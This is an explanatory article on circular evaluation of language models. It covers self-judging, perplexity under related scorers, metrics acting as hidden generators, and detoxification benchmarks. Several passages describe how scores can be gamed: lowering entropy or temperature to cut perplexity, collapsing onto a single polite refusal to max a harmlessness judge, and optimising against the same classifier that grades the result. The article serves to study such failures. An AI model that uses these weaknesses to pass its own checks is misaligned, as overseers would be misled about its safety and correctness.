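# Using a language model's own likelihood to certify its outputs as safe

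## What it means for a model to check its own output

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers and outside researchers often change what a model writes to make it safer. They may retrain it on more polite examples, steer its internal computations while it runs, filter its replies, or change the rule it uses to pick the next piece. Someone then has to show that the result, called a *modified output*, is acceptable.

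Paying people to read thousands of outputs is slow and expensive, so a language model often judges them instead, and sometimes it is the same model that wrote them. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on scoring machine-written reports, describes this practice as increasingly common and warns that it may inflate scores. It can happen unintentionally, when the writer and scorer run on the same underlying model. In *GREP* (2026), a method for evaluating computer-generated rooms, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was both one of the generators under evaluation and the judge in every reported evaluation. A cross-check with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 covered only six scenes, which the paper concedes is too few to establish whether either judge favours related models.

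### From next-token probabilities to perplexity

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) explain in *Language Models* that, given the text so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Each probability is strictly between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. The probability of a whole text, called its *likelihood*, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

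Likelihoods shrink as texts get longer, which makes them awkward to compare. Researchers therefore take the negative logarithm of each token's probability, average these values over the text, and raise *e* to the power of the average. The result is the *perplexity*:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_q(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $x$ is a text of $N$ tokens and $q$ is the *scorer*, the model that supplies the probabilities. If the text answers a prompt, the scorer also receives the prompt as input, but the average covers only the answer's tokens. The scorer can be a different model from the one that wrote the text. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses separate symbols for the scorer and the model that wrote the text. The same text generally has a different perplexity under each scorer.

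As an invented example, a scorer might give the four tokens of "Paris is in France", one per word, probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 1.61, 0.69 and 1.39, which add up to 5.99 and average 1.50. The perplexity is *e* to the power of 1.50, or about 4.5. Roughly, the scorer's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four or five equally likely tokens at each step. A text that the scorer predicted perfectly would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

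If "Texas" replaces "France" and the scorer gives that token a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to 10. The new sentence is also true, since there is a Paris in Texas. The perplexity is higher only because the scorer gave the last word a low probability.

### Three checks, and what each one measures

Perplexity is the oldest of three checks that developers commonly run on a model's output. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) surveys ways of scoring text without a human-written model answer. It finds that researchers often use a language model's probabilities to grade fluency, coherence and readability, treating high probability as high quality.

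The second check is *self-consistency*, the agreement among several answers sampled from one model for the same question. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a way to choose an answer. The model works through each problem many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and a majority vote decides the final answer. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Asked for the distance between the stops, Google's PaLM-540B gave 40 miles when it always took the most probable token. Two sampled solutions used different reasoning and both reached the correct answer, 25 miles. With 40 samples per problem, majority voting raised the model's accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The share of samples that agree with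 the majority can also serve as a confidence score. The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so using it on free text first requires a definition of when two answers agree.

The third check is a *judge*, a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. Its verdict is generated text, such as a score out of ten with a few sentences of reasons. Judges have become common because they need only a new prompt to handle a new task. But Ito and colleagues note that slight changes to the prompt can alter the grades.

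Developers use these checks to certify at least three properties: that a text is fluent, that it is correct, and that it is harmless. A text can easily have one of these properties without the others. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a sentence that breaks off after "The Declaration of Independence was signed by the Second Continental Congress in the year". Both "1501" and "1776" complete it fluently, but only "1776" is correct. Instructions for poisoning someone may be both fluent and correct but still harmful.

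Perplexity comes closest to measuring fluency, and even that only indirectly. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) recommends reading a summary's perplexity as the probability of the text under one particular model, with a built-in bias towards that model. One of its examples shows that a model can score a wrong translation above a correct one. A German sentence says that a man is not ill but has a bad hangover, and the German word for hangover, *Kater*, also means tomcat. Deutsch and colleagues took a translation model that serves as an automatic scorer and had it search for the translation it would score highest. It produced "he has only one powerful cat", with an average log-probability of −0.4 per token. The human translation, which got the hangover right, scored lower, at −1.6.

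Self-consistency directly measures how stable an answer is. Stability is often a fair guide to correctness, but it does not directly measure fluency or harm, and a model may repeat a dangerous answer as reliably as a safe one. Of the three checks, only a judge can be asked about harm. But its grade is a prediction about the property named in the prompt, and that prediction may track a different property. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language-model judges, cites evidence that they often conflate separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. A judge could similarly give an answer a high safety grade partly because it is well written.

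### Degrees of kinship

The model that performs any of these checks can be more or less closely related to the one that wrote the text. The closest case is the same model, with the same parameters. Running the check in a new conversation hides the earlier exchange but doesn't change the parameters. The next closest case is a pair of models in which one was derived from the other, either by further training or by training a new model on the older one's outputs. Models released together, such as a small and a large version, are less closely related but usually share a design and much of their training text. The most distant case is a model from another developer.

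A model trained on a judge's outputs may be more closely related to the judge than a larger model from the judge's own family is, even if another group trained it. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), judges favoured models trained on the judge's own outputs, even indirectly, well above models trained on the outputs of another model from the same family. This kind of relationship is hard to detect from outside because most developers do not disclose their training data, so a different company's name on a model is weak evidence of independence.

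A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share architecture, training data or descent, but researchers draw the boundary differently. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) counts a base model and the version trained further to follow instructions as two families, so some of its "cross-family" pairs come from a single developer.

### Circularity as shared error

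*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel et al., 2025) describes circularity in search engine research as a feedback loop in which the evaluator's assumptions and the system's design reinforce each other. Its example is BM25, a long-established formula for ranking documents. If a researcher defined the ten documents BM25 ranks highest as the relevant ones, BM25 would score 100% for its top ten, however good or bad its rankings were.

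A check is *circular* when it is computed from the model it is meant to approve, or from a closely related model, so that both can share the same errors. Every checker makes mistakes, but it can still be useful if they are more or less random. Mistakes are harmful when they fall on outputs the generator also got wrong, because those are the outputs the check is meant to catch.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *Verification Mirage*. They asked six small, openly available image-and-text models questions about medical images, then asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its own answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. To test whether the models were more lenient with their own errors than with others', Jin and colleagues also had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling it which model had written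 them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how easy each generator's errors were to accept, they found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own.

Even when the models worked the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same error, or a compatible one, in 79.0% of cases. This makes sense if checking an answer about an image takes the same skill as producing it. For some tasks, such as Sudoku, checking an answer is much easier than finding it, but checking a historical date requires knowing the date. Lu and colleagues found that checking by language models helps more on logical and mathematical problems than on factual recall.

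A small calculation shows how much shared errors weaken a check. Suppose a modified model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are unacceptable, and two checks each pass 95% of the acceptable ones. An independent check passes 20% of the unacceptable outputs, while a circular check, which shares most of the generator's errors, passes 80% of them.

| | No check | Independent check | Circular check |
|---|---|---|---|
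| Acceptable outputs passed (of 900) | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Unacceptable outputs passed (of 100) | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| All outputs passed | 1,000 | 875 | 935 |
| Unacceptable share of those passed | 10% | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The independent check removes most of the unsafe outputs, while the circular check removes very few. Yet the circular check has the higher pass rate, 93.5% against 87.5%, so a developer who published only pass rates would look better for having used it. Its overall accuracy can also mislead. It gives the right verdict on 875 of the 1,000 outputs, but a check that passed everything would be right on 900.

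Lu and colleagues propose a more informative measure called verifier gain, which is the share of passed answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the example, the independent check gains 7.7 percentage points and the circular check gains 1.4. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, they found that gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers. They also found that a checker accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking.

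Circular checks can carry real information, and even a gain of 1.4 points is an improvement. Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the majority answer was highly correlated with accuracy, so low agreement is a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. These checks miss confident wrong answers, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer looks equally certain whether or not that answer is true.

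How well a model's perplexity detects its own errors varies a good deal. Gorbett and Jana measured the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, OLMo-7B scored 0.60 when it computed the perplexity of its own answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from another developer, scored 0.90 on the same answers. But on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B scored 0.89 on its own answers, higher than Qwen2.5-7B's 0.77. These models are small by current standards, but the TriviaQA result is a reason not to assume that an outside model always does better.

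A signal that improves a system can still be unreliable for grading it. Dietz and colleagues took search systems entered in a 2024 competition and re-sorted their results with Umbrela, an automatic judge of relevance built on a language model. Human assessors judged the re-sorted results to be better. But Umbrela gave twelve of the re-sorted systems scores above 0.95 out of 1, while human assessors gave the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which of two re-sorted systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems.

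## What mathematics shows about scoring text with a related model

An experiment revealed Umbrela's inflated scores, but part of the problem with perplexity follows from its definition. A few lines of algebra show how little a low score can mean. Let $p$ be the scorer, which was $q$ in the perplexity formula, and let $q$ now be the model that writes the text.

### The average cost of a text

Suppose that $p$ scores its own writing. A sampled text $x$ costs $-\log p(x)$, its negative log-likelihood. To get the average cost, weight the cost of each text by the probability that the model writes it:

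$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log p(x)]=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)=H(p)$$

The sum is the definition of *entropy*, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero for a model that always writes the same text and largest for one that writes every text equally often. A model's average score on its own samples therefore measures only how varied its writing is. A model trained on an accurate encyclopedia and one trained on a copy full of false dates will give their own outputs the same average score if those outputs are equally varied.

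Now let a different model $q$ do the writing. The costs still come from $p$, but the weights come from $q$. Splitting $-\log p$ into $-\log q$ and $\log(q/p)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log p(x)]=-\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)+\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The new term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much higher the average negative log-likelihood of the writer's texts is under $p$ than under $q$. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. For texts of a fixed length, the entropy of $q$ plus this divergence determines the perplexity of the whole set of samples.

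Researchers came to trust perplexity for a different task, comparing several models on the same human writing. The entropy of that writing is the same for every model, so a lower perplexity means a closer fit. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, point out that this no longer holds when a model supplies the text, because the entropy then depends on the model being tested. They study diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Researchers usually grade these models by the perplexity of their output under GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019.

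The best possible average score is $-\log p(x^*)$, where $x^*$ is the text to which $p$ gives the most probability, because no text scores lower. Barring ties, a writer reaches this average only by producing $x^*$ every time.

In an invented example, a prompt has four possible one-token continuations, and $p$ gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Writer | Entropy | Divergence from $p$ | Perplexity under $p$ |
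|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of $p$ | 1.22 | 0 | 3.4 |
| $p$ at temperature 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 2.6 |
| Always the first continuation | 0 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Always the fourth continuation | 0 | 2.30 | 10.0 |

The exact copy of the scorer scores worse than a model that can produce only one word. The sampling setting *temperature* controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest tokens. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the first continuation from 0.5 to 0.74. This improves the writer's perplexity even though it moves the writer away from $p$.

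This calculation does not account for harm, because the formula contains only probabilities. Suppose the prompt asks for a child's dose of a medicine, the first continuation is a dangerous amount and the fourth is the right one. A model that always gives the dangerous dose scores 2.0, and a model that always gives the right dose scores 10. If the two doses were swapped, the first continuation would still score 2.0 and the fourth would still score 10. If a developer retrains $p$ until it reliably gives the right dose and then scores the new model with the old one, the new model gets a worse perplexity.

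### How little it takes to move the score

Lower entropy can reduce perplexity even when a model does not collapse onto one text. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) shows that if the divergence stays the same and the entropy per token falls by $\delta$, perplexity falls by a factor of $e^{\delta}$. A reduction of 0.1 therefore cuts perplexity by almost 10% without bringing the writing model's distribution any closer to the scorer's. In the paper's comparison of three diffusion models, small changes in temperature reversed the ranking. None of the settings produced obviously degenerate text, so a reader of any one comparison would have had no reason to doubt it.

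An obvious fix is to subtract the entropy, which leaves the divergence. This is feasible for a model that writes one token at a time, because the average of $-\log q$ over its samples estimates its entropy. Diffusion models do not give usable probabilities for whole texts, and Franca and Tong explain that samples alone are not enough to estimate the entropy. In a typical test with 1,024 samples, nearly every text is unique, so one cannot tell from them how many different texts the model can write. Pynadath and colleagues instead recommend running each model at many temperatures and comparing perplexities at equal entropy, using the variety of words in each sample as a proxy for the entropy of whole texts.

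Word variety is a weak proxy for text quality. One of Franca and Tong's samplers repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages. Its output had a wider spread of words than real web text and a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 17.1 for the real text.

Even a perfect correction for entropy would not solve the larger problem, because the score would still measure only how far the generator $q$ diverges from the scorer $p$. That divergence is zero when $q$ is an exact copy of $p$, including its errors, so the value of being close to $p$ depends on how good $p$ is. If both models learned the same false belief from the same pages, that belief adds nothing to the divergence.

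Giving the same answer every time is fine for many uses of a chatbot, such as looking up a boiling point, where there is one correct number. Loss of variety matters for stories, conversation and any test meant to sample the full range of what a model might write. The more serious problem for factual and safety questions is that a wrong answer can get the lowest perplexity, because perplexity measures only how likely the text is under the scoring model.

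Franca and Tong show that the argument about collapse applies to any method that grades outputs one at a time, including a judge that does not use likelihood. A model's average grade cannot exceed the highest grade given to any single text, and a model that always emits the top-graded text reaches that maximum. A judge that grades only harmlessness would thus be correct to give full marks to a model that answers every question with the same polite refusal, even though that model would be useless. In their experiments, judges did have one clear advantage over perplexity, since three of the four ranked all the nonsense samplers below every trained model.

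### Metrics as hidden writers

Deutsch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a broader class of scores. Their argument starts from what a text generator does. For an input $x$, such as a German sentence, a generator assigns a score to each possible output $y$ and searches for an output with a high score. A *reference-free* metric, one that works without a human-written model answer, also takes $x$ and $y$ and returns a score. Add a search procedure and the metric becomes a generator:

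$$g_M(x)=\arg\max_{y}\,M(x,y)$$

A metric that compares the output with a human reference escapes this argument, because it needs a third input that the generator doesn't have.

The best system according to a reference-free metric is therefore known before any systems are compared. It is the metric's own hidden generator, and other systems can raise their scores by becoming more like it. A search for high-scoring output produced the translation that turned a hangover into a powerful cat. In a sentence about defending *mit Mann und Maus*, an idiom for using every means available, the search produced "defended with man and mouse". That translation had an average log-probability of −0.4 per token, while the idiomatic human translation scored −4.8.

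A metric other than a language model's likelihood can also act as a hidden generator. COMET-QE, another translation metric, learned to predict the grades that people give to translations. Deutsch and colleagues had a strong translation system propose several candidates for each German sentence and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. This reranking reached a COMET-QE score of 0.478 for German to English, compared with 0.347 for the best entrant in a 2019 competition. Metrics that use human references rated the optimised outputs much less favourably, often at average quality or worse. No people graded these outputs, so it is uncertain how much worse they really were.

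To test for bias towards similar systems, the researchers treated each metric's highest-scoring output as the correct answer and measured how closely every system's output resembled it. Across systems, the average correlation between this resemblance and the metric's own score was 0.95 for the likelihood-based translation metric, 0.92 for COMET-QE, and 0.88 for QuestEval, a metric for summaries. In effect, each metric was scoring systems by their similarity to a generator implicit in the metric itself.

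The formal argument alone proves less than it may seem to. Any way of grading an output from the input has a highest-scoring output, even when the grader is a careful bilingual reader without a reference translation. If the reader's judgment is good, a generator that picks the reader's highest-scoring output is good too. The damage comes from the metric's errors and from systems that share or exploit them. COMET-QE, which learned from human grades, scored human translations below machine ones less often than the likelihood-based metric did. However, Agrawal and colleagues found no sign in 2021 that resemblance to the likelihood-based metric's own outputs distorted its ranking of systems. Deutsch and colleagues reply that a bias can exist without having changed the rankings in that data.

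The paper recommends such metrics for diagnosis, for example to flag translations that may contain a catastrophic error, but argues against using the score as a target or as proof of progress. If low perplexity were the goal of summarisation, the language model that computes it would already be the best possible summariser.

Changing to a second metric helps only partly. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, had a translation model generate 20 candidates per sentence and used the COMET metric to choose among them. On translations from English to Chinese, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4. Scores on several other neural metrics, which tend to have similar designs and training data, also rose. But BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human reference, fell from 44.5 to 40.2. Comparisons with human grades showed that COMET overstated the quality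 of translations it had helped to choose. Some of the gain may still have been real, since people usually prefer translations chosen this way. This version of COMET uses human references, so having a reference does not fully prevent a metric from overstating the quality of outputs it helped to select.

### One wrong token in a long text

Averages over many samples can hide bad texts, and perplexity can hide a bad token inside a single text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković and colleagues, 2026) proves that this must happen in a large class of models. The proof builds on a theorem about Transformers, the design behind most current language models, from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025).

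The theorem applies to decoder-only Transformers, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. It also requires the model to be *compact*, meaning that the numbers representing tokens and their positions stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, such a model has a threshold $\delta$ that depends on the model and the tolerance but not on the length of the text. If two inputs have equal length, end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of their tokens, the model's probabilities for the next token differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Roughly, this is because each layer takes a weighted average over the tokens so far, and in a long text one token has only a small share of that average.

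Veličković and colleagues apply this to a simple task, copying a string of zeros and ones. Suppose a model can copy every opening stretch of some infinite string, always giving the correct next bit a probability safely above one half. Flipping one bit in a long enough stretch alters less than a fraction $\delta$ of the input, so the model's predictions hardly change. At the flipped position it still predicts the old bit, and the copy is wrong.

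In the *correct* copy of the altered string, the model gives the flipped bit a low probability. The resulting log loss is bounded and averaged over the whole string, so as the strings get longer, the perplexity of the altered string approaches that of the original. This leads to the paper's main proposition, that if a compact decoder-only Transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong but to which it still assigns a very low perplexity.

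An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the effect of one error on perplexity shrinks as a text gets longer. If the model gives one wrong token a probability of 0.001 and every other token 0.999, a text of 10 tokens has a perplexity of 2.0, a clear warning. With 100 tokens it is 1.07, and with 1,000 it is 1.008, compared with 1.001 for a text without any error. A single token can be the difference between 5 and 50 milligrams, and in a long, well-written answer that error would barely change the perplexity.

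That calculation requires the correct text to score. A developer who scores the model's own output instead will find no surprising token in the wrong copy, because the model gave every bit it wrote, including the wrong one, a probability above one half. If the model was confident throughout, it would score its wrong copy almost as well as a right one.

Experiments on long documents support the point about averaging. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, looked for tokens whose probability rose sharply when a model could see the whole document instead of only a short stretch before the token. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens depended strongly on the distant text. Ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with models' scores on a benchmark of long-document tasks. Perplexity computed only on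 the tokens that depended on distant text had a correlation of −0.96, so models with lower perplexity on those tokens did better. Averaging more selectively can therefore make perplexity useful for some purposes, provided someone can identify the tokens that matter.

### Confidence and accuracy

Fang and colleagues blame the averaging and defend the underlying log-probabilities. Veličković and colleagues argue that the logarithm causes trouble of its own, and they show it with a simplified model that answers yes-or-no questions. The model is right on a fraction $a$ of them and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, $1-\gamma$. The average cost of the correct answers is then

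$$-a\log(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\log\gamma$$

Greater confidence lowers a model's log loss on questions it gets right and raises it on questions it gets wrong. The loss rises more on a wrong answer than it falls on a right one, because the logarithm is much steeper near zero than near one. Three invented models illustrate this.

| Share of answers correct | Probability given to the chosen answer | Perplexity of the correct answers |
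|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 | 1.74 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 2.00 |

The model with the lowest perplexity is the least accurate. It is more confident than the hesitant model in the top row, which lowers its perplexity more than its extra mistakes raise it. The model in the bottom row makes half as many mistakes, but each one raises its perplexity sharply. Selecting by perplexity will always rule out a completely confident model unless it is completely accurate.

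A developer may want perplexity to penalise overconfidence. The model in the middle row is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% probability to its answers, so people can take its probabilities at face value. The model in the bottom row is wrong on one question in ten but assigns near certainty to its answers, which could be dangerous if people act on that confidence. However, it is a mistake to treat a ranking by perplexity as a ranking by accuracy.

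To test whether the problem arises in training, Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer to determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Transformers are known to have difficulty applying this simple rule to strings longer than those they trained on. The researchers trained the model for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits, saving a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, perplexity predicted accuracy very well, with a correlation of −0.94 between its logarithm and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so copies with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities and was also among the most confident.

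The failure on long strings matters for safety testing because developers often want to know how a model will behave on inputs unlike its training data. However, the result comes from one small model on a task chosen because it is hard for Transformers. The strong result on familiar lengths shows that perplexity can work well when the test resembles the training data and the correct answers are available.

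### What an existence proof leaves open

The entropy calculation holds for any writer and any scorer that gives some probability to everything the writer produces. The result about copying assumes more. The model must be compact, choose its likeliest token at each step, and already copy at least one endless string correctly with a fixed margin of confidence. Compactness covers the common rotary method of encoding positions, but Pasten and colleagues list designs that fall outside it, including one that sharpens attention as texts get longer. They also leave open the case of a model that reasons in writing for longer as its input grows, as many current models do. A model that uses a program to copy the string would avoid the problem.

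The proof also doesn't establish how long a text must be before the effect appears, because that depends on a threshold nobody has computed for a deployed model. Pasten and colleagues provide some evidence that the effect can matter at ordinary lengths. They took 100 short Python functions, made a second version of each with a one-token syntax error, and asked models whether the code would compile. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, changed its answer between versions in only 21% of cases. Microsoft's Phi-4 never changed its answer. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, larger models changed their answers more often. These models had to answer with a single token, so the figures probably overstate the difficulty for newer models that can work through the code first.

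Such errors may be more common in normal use than their share of all possible strings suggests. Flipping one bit of a 1,000-bit string gives only 1,000 altered strings, out of roughly $10^{301}$ possible ones. But instead of random strings, people send models standard contracts with one changed clause and familiar medical questions with one unusual detail, which closely resemble the altered strings in the proof. An attacker could also look for such strings deliberately.

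The connection to safety is even weaker, because a miscopied bit is harmless and neither the proof nor the entropy formula defines harm. They show that an output can have low perplexity and still be wrong or dangerous, so low perplexity guarantees neither correctness nor safety. Whether dangerous outputs usually have low perplexity is a separate question that they do not answer. In a particular model, danger and perplexity could be related in either direction, and only measurements on outputs that people have labelled as safe or unsafe can show which.

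## Perplexity tests on detoxified and steered text

Many measurements of this kind come from research on *detoxification*, which means changing a model so that it writes fewer insults, threats and slurs. A typical paper reports one automatic score for toxicity and one for fluency, usually perplexity. The fluency score is meant to detect methods that remove toxic language only by making the model write badly. Several research teams also asked people to read the outputs, so we can check whether perplexity detected such methods.

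### A scorer from the same family

The detoxification method TIDE is a useful case because its inventors explain why they scored fluency with a relative of the model under test. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, leave the model's parameters alone and adjust its input. A language model first turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. TIDE makes 8 or 16 copies of the prompt's embeddings, adds a little random noise to each copy and lets the model continue all of them. Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, then rates each continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity. From these ratings TIDE estimates the direction in which toxicity rises:

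$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

Here $X$ stands for the original embeddings, $U_i$ for the noise in copy $i$, $\mu$ for the size of the noise and $\Phi$ for the toxicity of the continuation. TIDE moves the embeddings a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this until the toxicity rating falls below 0.5 or ten rounds have passed. The adjusted embeddings still correspond to the original words, so the prompt reads the same to a person.

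Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on four small models without safety training. Their hardest test used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, and each model wrote three continuations of 20 tokens per prompt. GPT-2 Large wrote at least one toxic continuation for 63.9% of the prompts without TIDE and for 0.3% with it. Perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.53.

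In each case, the scorer was a larger model from the same family. To check this choice, Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the outputs of all four unmodified models with a single model, Qwen3-14B.

| Writer | Same-family scorer | Perplexity under same-family scorer | Perplexity under Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.1-70B | 3.54 | 4.46 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 4.28 | 4.09 |
| Gemma 2-2B | Gemma 2-9B | 3.36 | 5.31 |
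| GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | 4.13 | 5.07 |

The shared scorer raised perplexity by 23% to 58% for the three models from other families and slightly lowered it for the Qwen model. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that a shared scorer has its own bias. Model families differ in training data and tokenization, so a sentence that is likely under one may be unlikely under another. They point out that scoring with Qwen3-14B makes Llama look less fluent than a Qwen model half its size, while they take same-family scoring to confirm that Llama is more fluent.

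They are right that this shared scorer is biased. But Qwen3-14B is related to one of the four writers, the only one whose perplexity did not rise. This suggests that a scorer assigns lower perplexity to text from a related model, which is a reason to choose a scorer from outside all four families but only a weak reason to give every model a related scorer.

The claim about Llama's fluency does not follow from the numbers. Llama's 3.54 and Qwen's 4.28 come from different scorers, so the gap could reflect the scorers as well as the texts. The Llama scorer is nearly nine times the size of the model it scores, while the Qwen scorer is only twice the size. A related model is also likely to give a text low perplexity whether or not the text is fluent, because the score includes the divergence between writer and scorer. The result confirms Llama's fluency only if perplexity under a related model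 measures fluency, which is the point in dispute.

Differences in tokenization add to the problem with same-family scoring. Suppose, as an invented example, that two scorers give a sentence the same probability, with a total negative log-likelihood of 30. If the first splits the sentence into 20 tokens, its perplexity is *e*^(30/20), or about 4.5. If the second splits it into 24 tokens, its perplexity is *e*^(30/24), or about 3.5. That gap is larger than the one between Qwen and Llama, and it comes entirely from tokenization. A shared scorer at least tokenizes every text the same way. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would put different scorers on a common scale.

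Saglam and Kalogerias also rely on the idea that a larger model should be more fluent. By that standard, same-family scoring does no better than the shared scorer. It ranks Gemma 2-2B ahead of Llama 3.1-8B, and GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, ahead of Qwen3-4B. Across the six possible pairs of the four models, same-family scoring favours the larger model in three, and the shared scorer does so in four. Four models are too few to settle the question, but these results don't support the argument from size.

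These results don't show whether the choice of scorer affects the ranking of detoxification methods, because only unmodified models wrote the outputs in the comparison. When several methods modify the same model and are judged with the same scorer, the scorer's bias can change their ranking only if it affects them unequally, which it may. TIDE leaves the model's own way of choosing tokens intact, while its main rival, reward-augmented decoding (RAD), uses a second trained model to change token probabilities. A scorer related to the original model might therefore assign lower perplexity to TIDE's outputs than to RAD's.

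Even a modest bias could matter, because Saglam and Kalogerias compare methods at similar levels of perplexity. They take the highest toxicity rating among the three continuations of each prompt and average these over prompts. With Llama 3.1-8B, TIDE's toxicity was 0.184 at a perplexity of 5.21, slightly better than the closest setting of RAD, which had 0.194 at 5.19. A stronger setting of RAD had 0.167 at 6.07. If an outside scorer raised TIDE's perplexity by a sixth and left RAD's unchanged, TIDE would have about the same perplexity as this stronger setting but higher toxicity. Scoring the modified outputs with a few unrelated models would show whether this happens.

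### Grading with the tool that guided the changes

TIDE's toxicity scores have a similar problem, because Perspective API both guides the changes and rates the result. TIDE stops as soon as a rating falls below 0.5, and the toxic rate counts continuations rated above 0.5, so TIDE gets a low rate almost automatically when its search succeeds. RAD and the other methods in the comparison had no such access to Perspective API. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge this and rated the same outputs again with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier.

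| Model | TIDE, Perspective | RAD, Perspective | TIDE, Detoxify | RAD, Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.237 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.151 | 0.206 | 0.112 | 0.145 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

TIDE stayed ahead on all four models. Its lead shrank from 25% to 6% on GPT-2 Large, as one would expect if TIDE had partly adapted to Perspective's quirks, but grew from 48% to 62% on Qwen3-4B. The re-test is good evidence that one classifier's errors do not explain most of the improvement.

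The toxicity comparison is less independent than it looks. It uses the RAD settings whose same-family perplexity came closest to TIDE's, so any bias in the fluency score carries over. Detoxify was also trained on online comments released by Jigsaw, and it may share some of Perspective's blind spots. Saglam and Kalogerias did not ask people to rate the outputs.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic. They removed toxic documents from its training text, rejected toxic outputs, steered the model away from toxic language, and combined these methods. They used Perspective to score the results, so they trained a separate classifier to reject outputs. Given harmless prompts, the unmodified model had a 44% chance of writing at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic in 25 attempts.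 The strongest combinations cut this to 1%.

Welbl and colleagues then had people rate 300 outputs from each version of the model. On average, the human ratings fell along with Perspective's, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But in the most heavily detoxified versions, people often disagreed with Perspective's remaining high scores. A further drop in the automatic score would therefore be weak evidence that readers find the text less offensive, and Welbl and colleagues conclude that the score is of limited use for guiding more detoxification. Their raters also disagreed with one another fairly often, so human ratings are an imprecise measure of toxicity too.

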